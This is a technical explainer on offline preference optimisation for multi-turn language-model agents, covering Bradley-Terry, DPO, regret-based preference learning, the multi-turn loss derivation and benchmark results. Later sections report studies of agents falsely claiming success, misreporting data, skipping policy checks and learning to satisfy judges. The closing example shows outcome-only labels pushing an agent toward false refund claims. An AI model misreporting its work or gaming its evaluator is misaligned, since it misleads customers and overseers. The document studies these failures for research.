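# Offline preference optimisation for long-horizon language-model agents

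## Agents, trajectories and learning from comparisons

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in an environment over several steps and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. The environment may be a website, a database, a simulated house or a shop's order system. Developers usually make an agent by training a pretrained model further, and offline preference optimisation is one family of methods for doing this. These methods use stored pairs of behaviours, one better and one worse, and train the model to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. The approach comes from chatbots, where each pair is two replies to the same prompt. An agent's attempt at a task may contain ten or twenty actions and receive a single score at the end, so it is much less clear what a comparison of two attempts shows about any one action.

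### The agent loop

Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop, and a customer reports that one item in an order arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, checks the shop's refund policy, picks the item to refund and issues the refund. The attempt gets a reward of 1 if the customer is refunded for the broken item and 0 otherwise. Before preference training, the agent picks the right item half the time and does the other three steps well, so about half its attempts succeed.

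Each of the four steps consists of an action and the observation that follows, such as a lookup command and the order record it returns. Many agents write some reasoning before the command. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) counts the reasoning and the command as one action, because the model generates them together. The full sequence from the customer's request to the end of the attempt is a trajectory, and its number of steps is the horizon, written $T$.

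The standard mathematical description is a Markov decision process. It has states, actions, rewards and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier. The latest screen alone would not satisfy the condition: the page with the refund rules does not list what the customer ordered. The remedy is to let the state be everything the agent has in view, normally the task and the whole history:

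$$s_t=(u,a_1,o_1,\ldots,a_{t-1},o_{t-1})$$

Here $u$ is the task instruction, $a_t$ the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ the observation that follows it. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) use this construction in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, forming the next state by joining the old state, the action and the new observation. Song and colleagues, and Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024) in *Watch Every Step!*, call the process *partially observable* because the agent never sees some of the shop's database. The difference is mostly in how the process is described, since the agent chooses its action based on the history in all three works.

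The agent's policy, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, is the probability with which a model with parameters $\theta$ chooses action $a$ in state $s$. (The shop's refund policy is only a text that the agent reads.) The probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ is then

$$p_\theta(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(o_t\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $p(s_1)$ is the probability of the task and $P$ is the environment's probability of returning a given observation. Training can change only the factors $\pi_\theta$.

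The state is the agent's full history, so two actions share a state only when everything before them is identical. An agent that reads the refund rules before the order record is in a different state from one that reads the order record first, even though both have the same facts.

The score at the end is the outcome reward, $R(\tau)$, and training aims to raise its expected value, $\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$. This reward can give partial credit. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) scores a simulated purchase by the share of requested attributes, options and price limits that the product meets, and lowers the score if the product is the wrong type. The agent receives this score only when it clicks "buy". Some environments also reward intermediate progress, and the general formulation in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues,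 2025) allows for both kinds of reward. The same survey treats preference training for chatbots as the degenerate case with $T=1$, where the episode ends after the model gives one reply to one prompt and receives one score.

### Learning by imitation

Preference training for agents usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate demonstrated actions. For a collection $\mathcal{D}$ of expert trajectories, the loss is

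$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

An action is a string of tokens (words or fragments of words), and its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Song and colleagues leave instruction and observation tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to write commands but not to predict the shop's responses. The "expert" can be a language model. Xiong and colleagues, for example, prompted GPT-4 to carry out the tasks and kept only the trajectories with correct outcomes.

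This kind of imitation gives the agent no examples of what to avoid. Shi and colleagues also worry that errors compound, because after one mistake the agent enters states that the demonstrations do not contain, acts poorly there, and drifts further away. How much this matters over long tasks is not settled. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point to recent theory and experiments in which imitation does not get worse as the horizon grows, provided that training minimises the loss exactly. Training a neural network cannot guarantee this, and they know of no study that measures the effect of the remaining error.

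The reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. Preference training starts from this model and discourages the new policy from moving far from it. In the refund example, the reference policy is the agent that picks the right item half the time.

### From comparisons to a loss

Suppose someone compares two replies, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each reply has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good it is, and that the chance of preferring the first is

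$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". Two replies with equal rewards are each preferred with a probability of 50%. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward reply a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by imagining a judge who perceives each reward with random noise added and picks the reply with the larger total. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is exactly this formula. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so comparisons cannot determine their absolute level. Adding 10 to the reward of every reply to a prompt leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

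The older way to use such comparisons has two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the preferences, and then use reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, collapsed the two stages into one. They begin with the usual objective of the second stage, which is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

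averaged over prompts. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and $\beta>0$ sets the price of moving. This problem has a known solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy takes the reference probabilities, tilts them towards high reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible reply, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation also runs backwards and gives the reward in terms of the policy:

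$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both and disappears from the difference that Bradley-Terry needs. (With many turns this cancellation takes more care.) What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big],\qquad h_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

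Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the chosen reply and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The fraction is a reply's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and the log-ratio $h_\theta$ is the logarithm of that fraction. The log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$ acts as an implicit reward, so no separate reward model is needed.

The refund agent's third step shows the arithmetic. Treat the history after two steps as the prompt, the broken item as the chosen reply and some other item as the rejected one. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. With $\beta=0.5$, the loss on this one pair takes the following values:

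| Probability of right item | Probability of wrong item | Difference of log-ratios | Loss | Weight of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.386 | 0.405 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.386 | 1.099 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.386 | 0.405 | 0.33 |

In the second row, the log-ratios are $\log(0.8/0.5)=0.470$ and $\log(0.2/0.5)=-0.916$. Their difference is 1.386, half of that is 0.693, $\sigma(0.693)$ is two thirds, and $-\log(2/3)$ is 0.405. The last column gives the weight on each pair's gradient, leaving out a constant factor of $\beta$. This weight is large while the policy ranks the two items wrongly and shrinks once the order is right. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could cause the model to degenerate. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss in the second row would be 0.626, so the policy would have to move further from the reference to reach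 0.405.

In the fourth row, half of the probability has moved to a third output, such as a refund for the entire order. The agent now picks the right item less often than before training, yet the loss is as low as in the second row, because the DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two replies. Xiong and colleagues regard this weakness as a particular danger for agents, which have far fewer correct actions than incorrect ones. They add the SFT loss on successful trajectories to keep the probability of correct actions high.

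### What "offline" means

People call a training method offline for at least three reasons, and a method can be offline in one respect and not in another.

Researchers differ on whether "offline" training can include returning to the environment for new data. An agent's preference pairs usually come from running the agent. In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) let a frozen policy explore once, build their pairs from the results, and never return to the environment during training. Xiong and colleagues also describe their learning as offline, but they send the updated agent back to collect new pairs for up to four rounds. "Semi-online" is a clearer term for training on data refreshed at intervals. "Offline" then means training on data fixed in advance, and "online" means training throughout on data newly produced by the current policy.

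Whether a pair compares the current policy's actions is separate from whether collecting it requires the environment. The current refund agent could generate a new choice of item for a stored history, and a person could judge it without anyone touching the shop's system. Conversely, a frozen policy can run in the environment for days and produce data that the trained policy would no longer produce. Training on those old pairs may then correct mistakes the agent has stopped making and fail to correct the ones it has begun to make.

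The labels may come from people, another model or the environment. Song and colleagues mark the trajectory with the higher outcome reward as better and drop pairs with equal rewards. Xiong and colleagues need labels for intermediate steps, so they use rollouts, in which the SFT agent continues from a given point to the end of the task five times, and take the average outcome as the score. This score depends on the SFT agent's ability, and a more skilled agent might get different results from the same point.

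| Training | Use of the environment | Behaviour compared | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | None | Two replies from the reference policy | People |
| Song and colleagues | Before each of one or two rounds | Expert trajectory and the agent's own | Outcome reward |
| Xiong and colleagues | Before each of up to four rounds | Expert behaviour and the agent's own | Outcome reward and rollouts |
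| Gao and colleagues | Once, before preference training | Expert behaviour and the reference policy's | Outcome reward and rollouts |
| Online reinforcement learning, such as GRPO | Throughout | The current policy's own attempts | Usually outcome reward |

### The test environments

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from a few benchmarks. "Long-horizon" is a relative term here, since expert trajectories average between about 5 and 14 turns in the three environments that Song and colleagues use.

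- ALFWorld, from Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), *ALFWorld*, tests household tasks carried out through text, such as putting a washed apple in the fridge. Expert runs average 10.1 turns in Song and colleagues' data, and the longest in Xiong and colleagues' data has 20.
- WebShop tests whether an agent can find and buy a product that fits a written request. Expert runs in Song and colleagues' data average 4.9 turns, but the human experts whom Yao and colleagues recruited visited 11.3 pages on average and, in one case, 114.
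- ScienceWorld, from Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), *ScienceWorld*, tests 30 kinds of elementary science task, such as finding out whether a fork conducts electricity. Expert runs average 14.4 turns even after Song and colleagues excluded two task types with very long solutions; Wang and colleagues capped attempts at 100 steps.
- InterCode-SQL, part of *InterCode* (2023), tests whether an agent can answer a question by writing database queries and reading what they return. The longest expert run in Xiong and colleagues' data has 10 turns.
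- τ-bench retail, one of two domains in *τ-bench* (2024), is the closest to the refund example. It tests customer service for an online shop, and *MUA-RL* (2025) describes tasks that require conversation, tool calls and the user's confirmation. A run lasts as long as the conversation does.
- StableToolBench tests whether an agent can choose and combine software services to meet a request, with simulated services in place of unreliable live ones. A request may need one call or a chain of them.
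- Mind2Web tests tasks on real websites by comparing the agent's actions with recordings of people doing the same tasks, typically several actions long.
- GAIA tests a general assistant on questions that call for web search, file reading and other tools. Some take a few steps and others a long chain.

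## What a preference between two pieces of behaviour expresses

The Bradley-Terry model turns a difference in rewards into a probability of preference, but it does not define the reward of a piece of behaviour. This matters little for a chatbot's reply, which is complete and gets one score, but part of an agent's attempt may receive no score. Someone who prefers one part to another could be comparing the rewards the agent collected in each or the quality of its decisions, and the two comparisons can favour different parts.

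### Return and regret

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) sets out two readings of a preference between segments, where a segment, written $\xi$ here, is a part of a trajectory. On the first reading, people compare the partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the segment. On the second, they compare regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best available.

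Regret needs two more quantities. The value $V^*(s)$ is the expected sum of all rewards still to come from state $s$ if the best possible policy continues from there. When the only reward arrives at the end, this is simply the expected final reward. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same expectation if the agent first takes action $a$. Their difference is the advantage, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. (For an ordinary policy, value and advantage have the same definitions with that policy continuing, and an action better than the policy's average has a positive advantage.) The regret of a segment adds up the shortfalls:

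$$\mathrm{regret}(\xi)=\sum_{t\in\xi}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]=-\sum_{t\in\xi}A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

The probability of preferring $\xi_1$ to $\xi_2$ is then $\sigma$ of the difference in returns on the first reading, and $\sigma(\mathrm{regret}(\xi_2)-\mathrm{regret}(\xi_1))$ on the second.

In the refund example the only reward arrives at the end. Assume that every action has a certain result and that the agent cannot undo a mistake:

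| Part of the attempt | Reward collected | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–2: reads the order, then the refund policy | 0 | 0 |
| Steps 1–2: reads the order, then closes the request | 0 | 1 |
| Step 3: picks the broken item | 0 | 0 |
| Step 3: picks another item | 0 | 1 |
| Step 4: refunds the broken item | 1 | 0 |
| Step 4: refunds the other item, picked at step 3 | 0 | 0 |

Every part before the last step has a return of zero, so a judge who went by return could only choose between them at random. A judge who went by regret would prefer the right item to the wrong one 73% of the time. In the last row, refunding the wrong item carries no regret because the attempt could no longer succeed by then. The regret belongs to step 3, where the agent made the mistake.

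The return and regret readings agree on whole attempts. The successful attempt has a return 1 higher and a regret 1 lower than the failed one. Knox and colleagues show that the readings agree whenever two complete runs start from the same state and chance plays no part. They can differ when attempts are cut into parts or luck is involved. Buying a winning lottery ticket brings a high return but still has regret, because it was a poor bet. For this reason, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, add a third model, which adds the reward collected in a segment to the change in value from its start to its end. This model matches regret unless chance plays a part, in which case it gives credit for good luck.

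In a study by Knox and colleagues, the regret model predicted people's preferences better than the return model, but neither predicted individual answers well. The researchers taught people a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, then collected 1,812 preferences between pairs of segments from 50 of them. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for the return model and 0.57 for the regret model. This means the return model assigned a probability of about 54% to a typical answer, and the regret model about 57%.

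A theoretical argument also favours regret. Suppose one reward function subtracts a point for every step until the agent finishes, and another adds a point for every step. The best policy finishes quickly under the first function and never finishes under the second. But under either function, any two segments of equal length have the same return, so no number of return-based comparisons between them could distinguish the two functions. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons always contain enough information to recover the best policies.

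People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed some participants the return or regret of each segment, and trained others to judge by one of the two. Both groups' answers moved close to the intended model. Rewording the question had a weaker effect, which was significant only in some settings. These results come from small driving games, and I would be cautious about applying the numbers to agents that work through text.

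### Contrastive preference learning

Computing regret seems to require $V^*$ and $Q^*$, which nobody has for a real shop. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid the problem by changing the objective slightly. They add a bonus for keeping the policy random, with a weight $\alpha>0$. The best policy under this objective satisfies a known identity:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}\qquad\text{so}\qquad A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

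An action's advantage is therefore its log-probability under the best policy, multiplied by $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$, the best refund agent picks the right item 73% of the time and the wrong one 27%, so the advantages are −0.31 and −1.31. Their difference is still 1, as in the table, but the right choice now has an advantage slightly below zero because the policy sometimes picks the wrong item.

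Hejna and colleagues put this expression into the regret model and replace the unknown best policy with the one in training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPL}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{t}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)-\alpha\sum_{t}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)\Big)\Big]$$

The plus sign marks the chosen segment and the minus sign the rejected one. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives later steps less weight. Training needs no reward model or value estimate. If the preferences follow regret and the data are unlimited, the loss recovers the best policy. DPO is the special case in which each segment is one action, both segments start from the same state, and a reference policy replaces the randomness bonus.

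The loss is unreliable when segments differ in length, as an agent's successful and failed attempts often do. Log-probabilities are negative, so every extra step lowers a segment's total. If the agent gives each of its actions a probability of 0.8 and $\gamma=1$, four steps add up to −0.89 and ten steps to −2.23. The longer segment scores lower even if every action in it was right. Hejna and colleagues' proof covers only segments of one fixed length, and Shi and colleagues regard this restriction as a serious limit on the method's use.

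The experiments also differed somewhat from language-agent tasks. Hejna and colleagues trained simulated robot arms on six tasks, using 64-step segments. They made the labels from a near-perfect agent's estimates of regret, so the data followed the preference model that the method assumes. With one comparison per pair of segments and direct access to the simulator's state, the method beat the earlier offline approaches on five of the six tasks. Results were mixed on four simulated walking and hopping datasets with 100 or 500 human preferences each. On one, the method scored 48, against 72 for an approach that first learns a reward. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the labels there did not follow regret, since a single person had produced them using rules planned in advance.

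### Where the labels come from

In the standard account, given by Zeng and colleagues, a preference label records a person's choice between two replies. Most published agent experiments instead derive labels from task success, an expert demonstration or a model judge. In *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) rank attempts with a fixed rule or a model that scores outcomes. An attempt counts as positive in WebShop if its success score is above 0, and in SOTOPIA, a set of role-played social conversations, if its goal-completion score is above 6.

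Labels from a fixed rule lose information that human labels can carry about how much better one behaviour is than another. If people choose one reply over another 73% of the time, Bradley-Terry implies a reward gap of 1. A rule that compares two scores always prefers the higher one, so 0.9 against 0.8 produces the same label as 1 against 0. Hejna and colleagues point out that when the labels for two actions never conflict, the loss keeps falling until the rejected action's probability reaches zero, which would imply an infinite reward gap. How far the policy moves then depends more on the training settings than on how much better the chosen behaviour was.

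An expert demonstration brings a different assumption, that the expert acted well throughout. Its final success does not establish this for each step.

Model judges can read the whole log but may still misread it. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied "false success" in 9,876 attempts on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. False success occurs when an agent tells the customer that the job is done although the database shows otherwise. It made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated user can also check and change things.

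Advani then used five language models as judges, with several prompts, to tell false successes from real ones. Each judge was measured by how often it rated a random false success as more suspect than a random real one, where 50% is guessing. The best result was 64%, and giving the judges the full task specification did not raise it. The judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. The judges also scored attempts one at a time, and comparing two attempts side by side may be easier.

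When Advani compared failures that the agent had claimed as successes with failures it had admitted, the judges rated the admitted failures as worse in roughly 70% to 82% of comparisons, depending on the judge and prompt. The two kinds of attempt differed largely in how confidently the agent closed the conversation. Preference pairs built from such verdicts would train an agent to claim success when it has failed.

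People read 200 failed attempts and judged whether the agent had claimed success or admitted failure. Their judgements matched Advani's keyword rules on 91.5% of the attempts. After correction for chance, the agreement was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. This supports the study's labels, but it does not measure how often two people agree about the quality of a long attempt.

### The skipped policy check

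Suppose two agents both refund a broken item, but only one read the shop's refund policy first. Both get an outcome reward of 1. A method that drops ties, like that of Song and colleagues, discards the pair, so the agent learns nothing from the comparison about checking the policy.

The two attempts can still enter the data through other pairs, where the effect may be harmful. Suppose agents that check succeed 50% of the time and agents that skip the check succeed 60%, perhaps because a shorter attempt leaves less room for error. If each pair contains one randomly chosen attempt of each kind, only the attempt without the check succeeds in 30% of pairs, only the attempt with the check succeeds in 20%, and the rest are ties. After the ties are dropped, 60% of the remaining pairs favour the attempt that skipped the check.

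Whether skipping the check was a mistake depends on what the reward covers. If the shop's policy forbids some refunds and the reward also covers refusing those correctly, the agent that skipped it was lucky this time, and its decision has regret. Outcome labels can reveal this over many tasks if some of them involve a forbidden refund. If the check never changes the result, skipping it has no regret under the outcome reward, and outcome data cannot show that the shop wants it done. The shop may still want it, for instance so that it can later show why it paid, but the data will reflect this only if the labels favour doing the check.

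Such cases are common. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) gave GPT-5 the policy and the expected solution and had it review attempts on τ-bench. They counted a success as "corrupt" if the agent broke a rule, misstated the policy, misreported data, claimed actions it had not taken, ignored the user's wishes or left a question unanswered. Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the agent and the domain. Skipped checks account for only some of the violations. In the airline tasks, actions that broke the policy made up 24% to 35% of violations.

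Counting only clean successes changes which agent looks better in retail:

| Agent | Success rate | Success without violations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |

Cao and colleagues manually checked all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged, and confirmed 94% to 95% of the flags for each agent. This result is not directly comparable with Advani's, which looks far worse, because the two measure different things. The manual check measured how often a flag was right, but not how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also only had to look for specific faults on a list, which is easier than deciding whether a confident agent had finished.

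Developers who want an agent to follow the shop's rules as well as complete refunds can change how they decide which attempt is "chosen". Cao and colleagues use their stricter score only for evaluation, but it could also label training pairs. The attempt with the check would get 1 and the attempt without it 0, so the pair would no longer be a tie. The labels would then contain the judge's errors, and an agent might learn to satisfy the judge without following the rule. The score also treats a badly worded answer about the policy as seriously as a forbidden refund, so a developer would probably want to weight violations by the harm they do. A judge can check compliance only with written rules.

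## Extending the preference loss from one reply to many turns

The single-reply DPO loss is simple because both replies answer the same prompt, so the normalising term $Z(x)$ cancels when they are compared. Two multi-turn attempts at handling a refund start from the same customer request but then pass through different states, each with its own normalising term. These terms still cancel if the environment always responds to an action in the same way. If its responses are partly random, a remainder stays in the loss and can train the agent away from good behaviour.

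### Deriving the loss

The objective is the same as for a chatbot, except that the agent pays for moving away from the reference policy at every step:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Let $V(s)$ be the highest expected result from state $s$ onwards, after subtracting the penalty for all future departures from the reference policy. (The value $V^*$ in the discussion of regret did not include this penalty.) The agent makes no decisions after the last observation, so $V(s_{T+1})=R(\tau)$. Let $Q(s_t,a_t)$ be the expected value of $V(s_{t+1})$ after the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$.

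At any single step, the agent faces the chatbot's problem with $Q$ in place of the reward. The solution therefore has the same form:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},\qquad V(s)=\beta\log Z(s)$$

Taking logarithms gives the log-ratio of each action under the best policy:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)$$

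The environment's response may turn out better or worse than expected. Call the difference the surprise, $\delta_t=V(s_{t+1})-Q(s_t,a_t)$. The right-hand side is then $V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)-\delta_t$. When these terms are added up over the whole attempt, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the two ends survive:

$$\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=R(\tau)-V(s_1)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t$$

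Two attempts at the same task have the same starting value $V(s_1)$, so it drops out when one sum is subtracted from the other. If transitions are deterministic, meaning that a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state, every surprise is zero. The difference between the two sums then equals the difference in reward, which is what the Bradley-Terry model needs. The loss becomes

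$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}\right)\right]$$

where $w$ marks the chosen attempt and $l$ the rejected one.

We can check this with the refund agent, which picks the right item half the time and does everything else correctly, so only the third step matters. With $\beta=0.5$, the starting value is $0.5\log(0.5e^{2}+0.5)=0.717$, and the best policy picks the right item 88% of the time. For the right choice, the log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$ is $0.5\log(0.88/0.5)=0.283$, which equals the reward of 1 minus 0.717. For the wrong choice, it is −0.717, which equals the reward of 0 minus 0.717. The difference between these two values is exactly 1, the same as the difference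 between the rewards.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived this result for text generation in *From r to Q*. They treat each token as an action that is added to the current text to form the next state, so the action fully determines the next state. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024, a different group from the one behind *Watch Every Step!*) extended the result to agents that receive messages from outside, and called the resulting loss M-DPO. Their printed formula swaps the chosen and rejected attempts, so using it as written would train the agent towards the worse attempts. Song and colleagues had already trained agents with the same sum of log-ratios, but without a derivation.

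The attempts can differ in length. Contrastive preference learning penalises longer segments, but here an extra step has no effect by itself, because its log-ratio is zero until training changes the action's probability.

The two attempts being compared need to start in the same state and run to the end. If the comparison stops midway, the values of their last states stay in the formula, and these values usually differ. *SPPD* (2025), a method for training models on single steps of mathematical reasoning, accounts for this by adding the difference to the loss. It estimates the values with a process reward model, which scores intermediate steps.

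The task the agent receives can still be random. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same cancellation in online training to replace a difficult optimisation problem with a simpler one, and allows both the task and the final score to be random.

### Leaving out the observations

The sums contain only the agent's actions. An attempt's log also contains order records, error messages and the customer's replies, and a language model assigns probabilities to those tokens too. The derivation excludes them because the environment produces them, not the agent. The environment's probability of returning an observation is the same under the new policy and the reference policy, so it cancels from the ratio.

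If a developer feeds the whole log into the single-reply loss, the ratio also includes the model's own predictions of the observations, which do change during training. The refund agent could then lower the loss by getting better at predicting the order record in the successful attempt and worse at predicting it in the failed one, neither of which helps it choose an item. In practice, developers "mask" the observation tokens, setting their contribution to the loss to zero. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) does the same for agents trained on a range of interactive tasks.

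Xiong, Shi and colleagues measured the difference. Their agents solve mathematics problems by writing Python code and reading what it returns, for up to six rounds. For each problem they sampled 30 attempts and paired a random correct one with a random incorrect one. They discarded attempts in which the last piece of code had failed and the model gave the right answer anyway, presumably from memory. They collected new data three times, so the training is semi-online. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on the harder MATH:

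| Model | SFT | DPO with observations included | M-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1 7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1 7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

Masking observations added 1.1 to 2.5 points in all eight comparisons. Some of the harm from including them may come from bad code, which can produce long, strange error messages that the model then learns to predict.

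The choice of reference policy mattered more. In these runs, the latest model became the reference policy after each round. With the SFT model as the reference throughout, as the derivation assumes, Gemma-1.1 reached only 79.9% and 48.0%. Replacing the reference lets the policy move further from the SFT model in total, which seems to help when the reward reliably checks the answer.

### Falling probabilities

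Even when training works, the chosen attempts may become less likely. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues explain this with a short identity. Averaged over the actions that the reference policy would take, the log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

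and a KL divergence is never negative. Any change to the policy therefore lowers the log-ratio on average. If SFT has just taught the reference policy to imitate the chosen attempts, those attempts are typical of what it would do, and their log-ratios tend to fall too. Over many turns the falls add up.

One remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen attempts, as *Watch Every Step!* does. In the mathematics experiments, this kept the probabilities higher but lowered Gemma-1.1's scores from 83.9% to 81.7% on GSM8K and from 51.2% to 49.5% on MATH. When the model had received only 100 steps of SFT, the extra loss instead raised its scores after one round of M-DPO, from 57.8% to 61.0% on GSM8K and from 27.9% to 30.1% on MATH. The remedy seems most useful when the model has not yet learned the task from demonstrations.

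### When luck decides the outcome

Suppose the shop's server fails on one refund in ten, and the agent can do nothing to fix it. In two attempts at the same task, the agent reads the order, checks the policy, picks the broken item and submits the refund. In the first attempt, the refund goes through and the agent confirms it. In the second, the server returns an error, and the agent apologises and explains that the refund has failed. The first attempt gets an outcome reward of 1 and the second gets 0, so the second is labelled as rejected in the preference pair.

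Both attempts take the same first four actions in the same states, so the log-ratios of those actions cancel. This leaves the log-ratio of the confirmation minus the log-ratio of the apology. Training can lower the loss only by making the confirmation more likely after a successful refund or the apology less likely after an error.

The best policy would act as the reference policy does after both the error and the successful refund, because the agent's actions can no longer affect the reward, which is 0 after the error and 1 after the refund. Before the server responds, the expected reward is 0.9, so a successful refund raises it by 0.1 and an error lowers it by 0.9. These changes account for the entire difference in reward, but the loss leaves them out and so attributes the difference to the agent's words.

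The effect can be large. Suppose the reference policy gives the confirmation and the apology a probability of 95% each in their respective states, and $\beta=0.5$. If the labels were as uncertain as Bradley-Terry assumes, the loss would be lowest when the log-ratios differed by 2. Raising the confirmation from 95% to 100% adds only 0.05 to this difference, so the apology would have to fall to about 14%. A fixed rule always labels the successful refund as preferred, so training on its labels would push the apology's probability even lower.

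When a reply loses probability, other replies must gain it, such as a false statement that the customer has been refunded. Under an outcome reward, pairing a failed attempt that apologises with one that makes a false claim would not correct this, because both score 0 and a tie gives no preference to train on.

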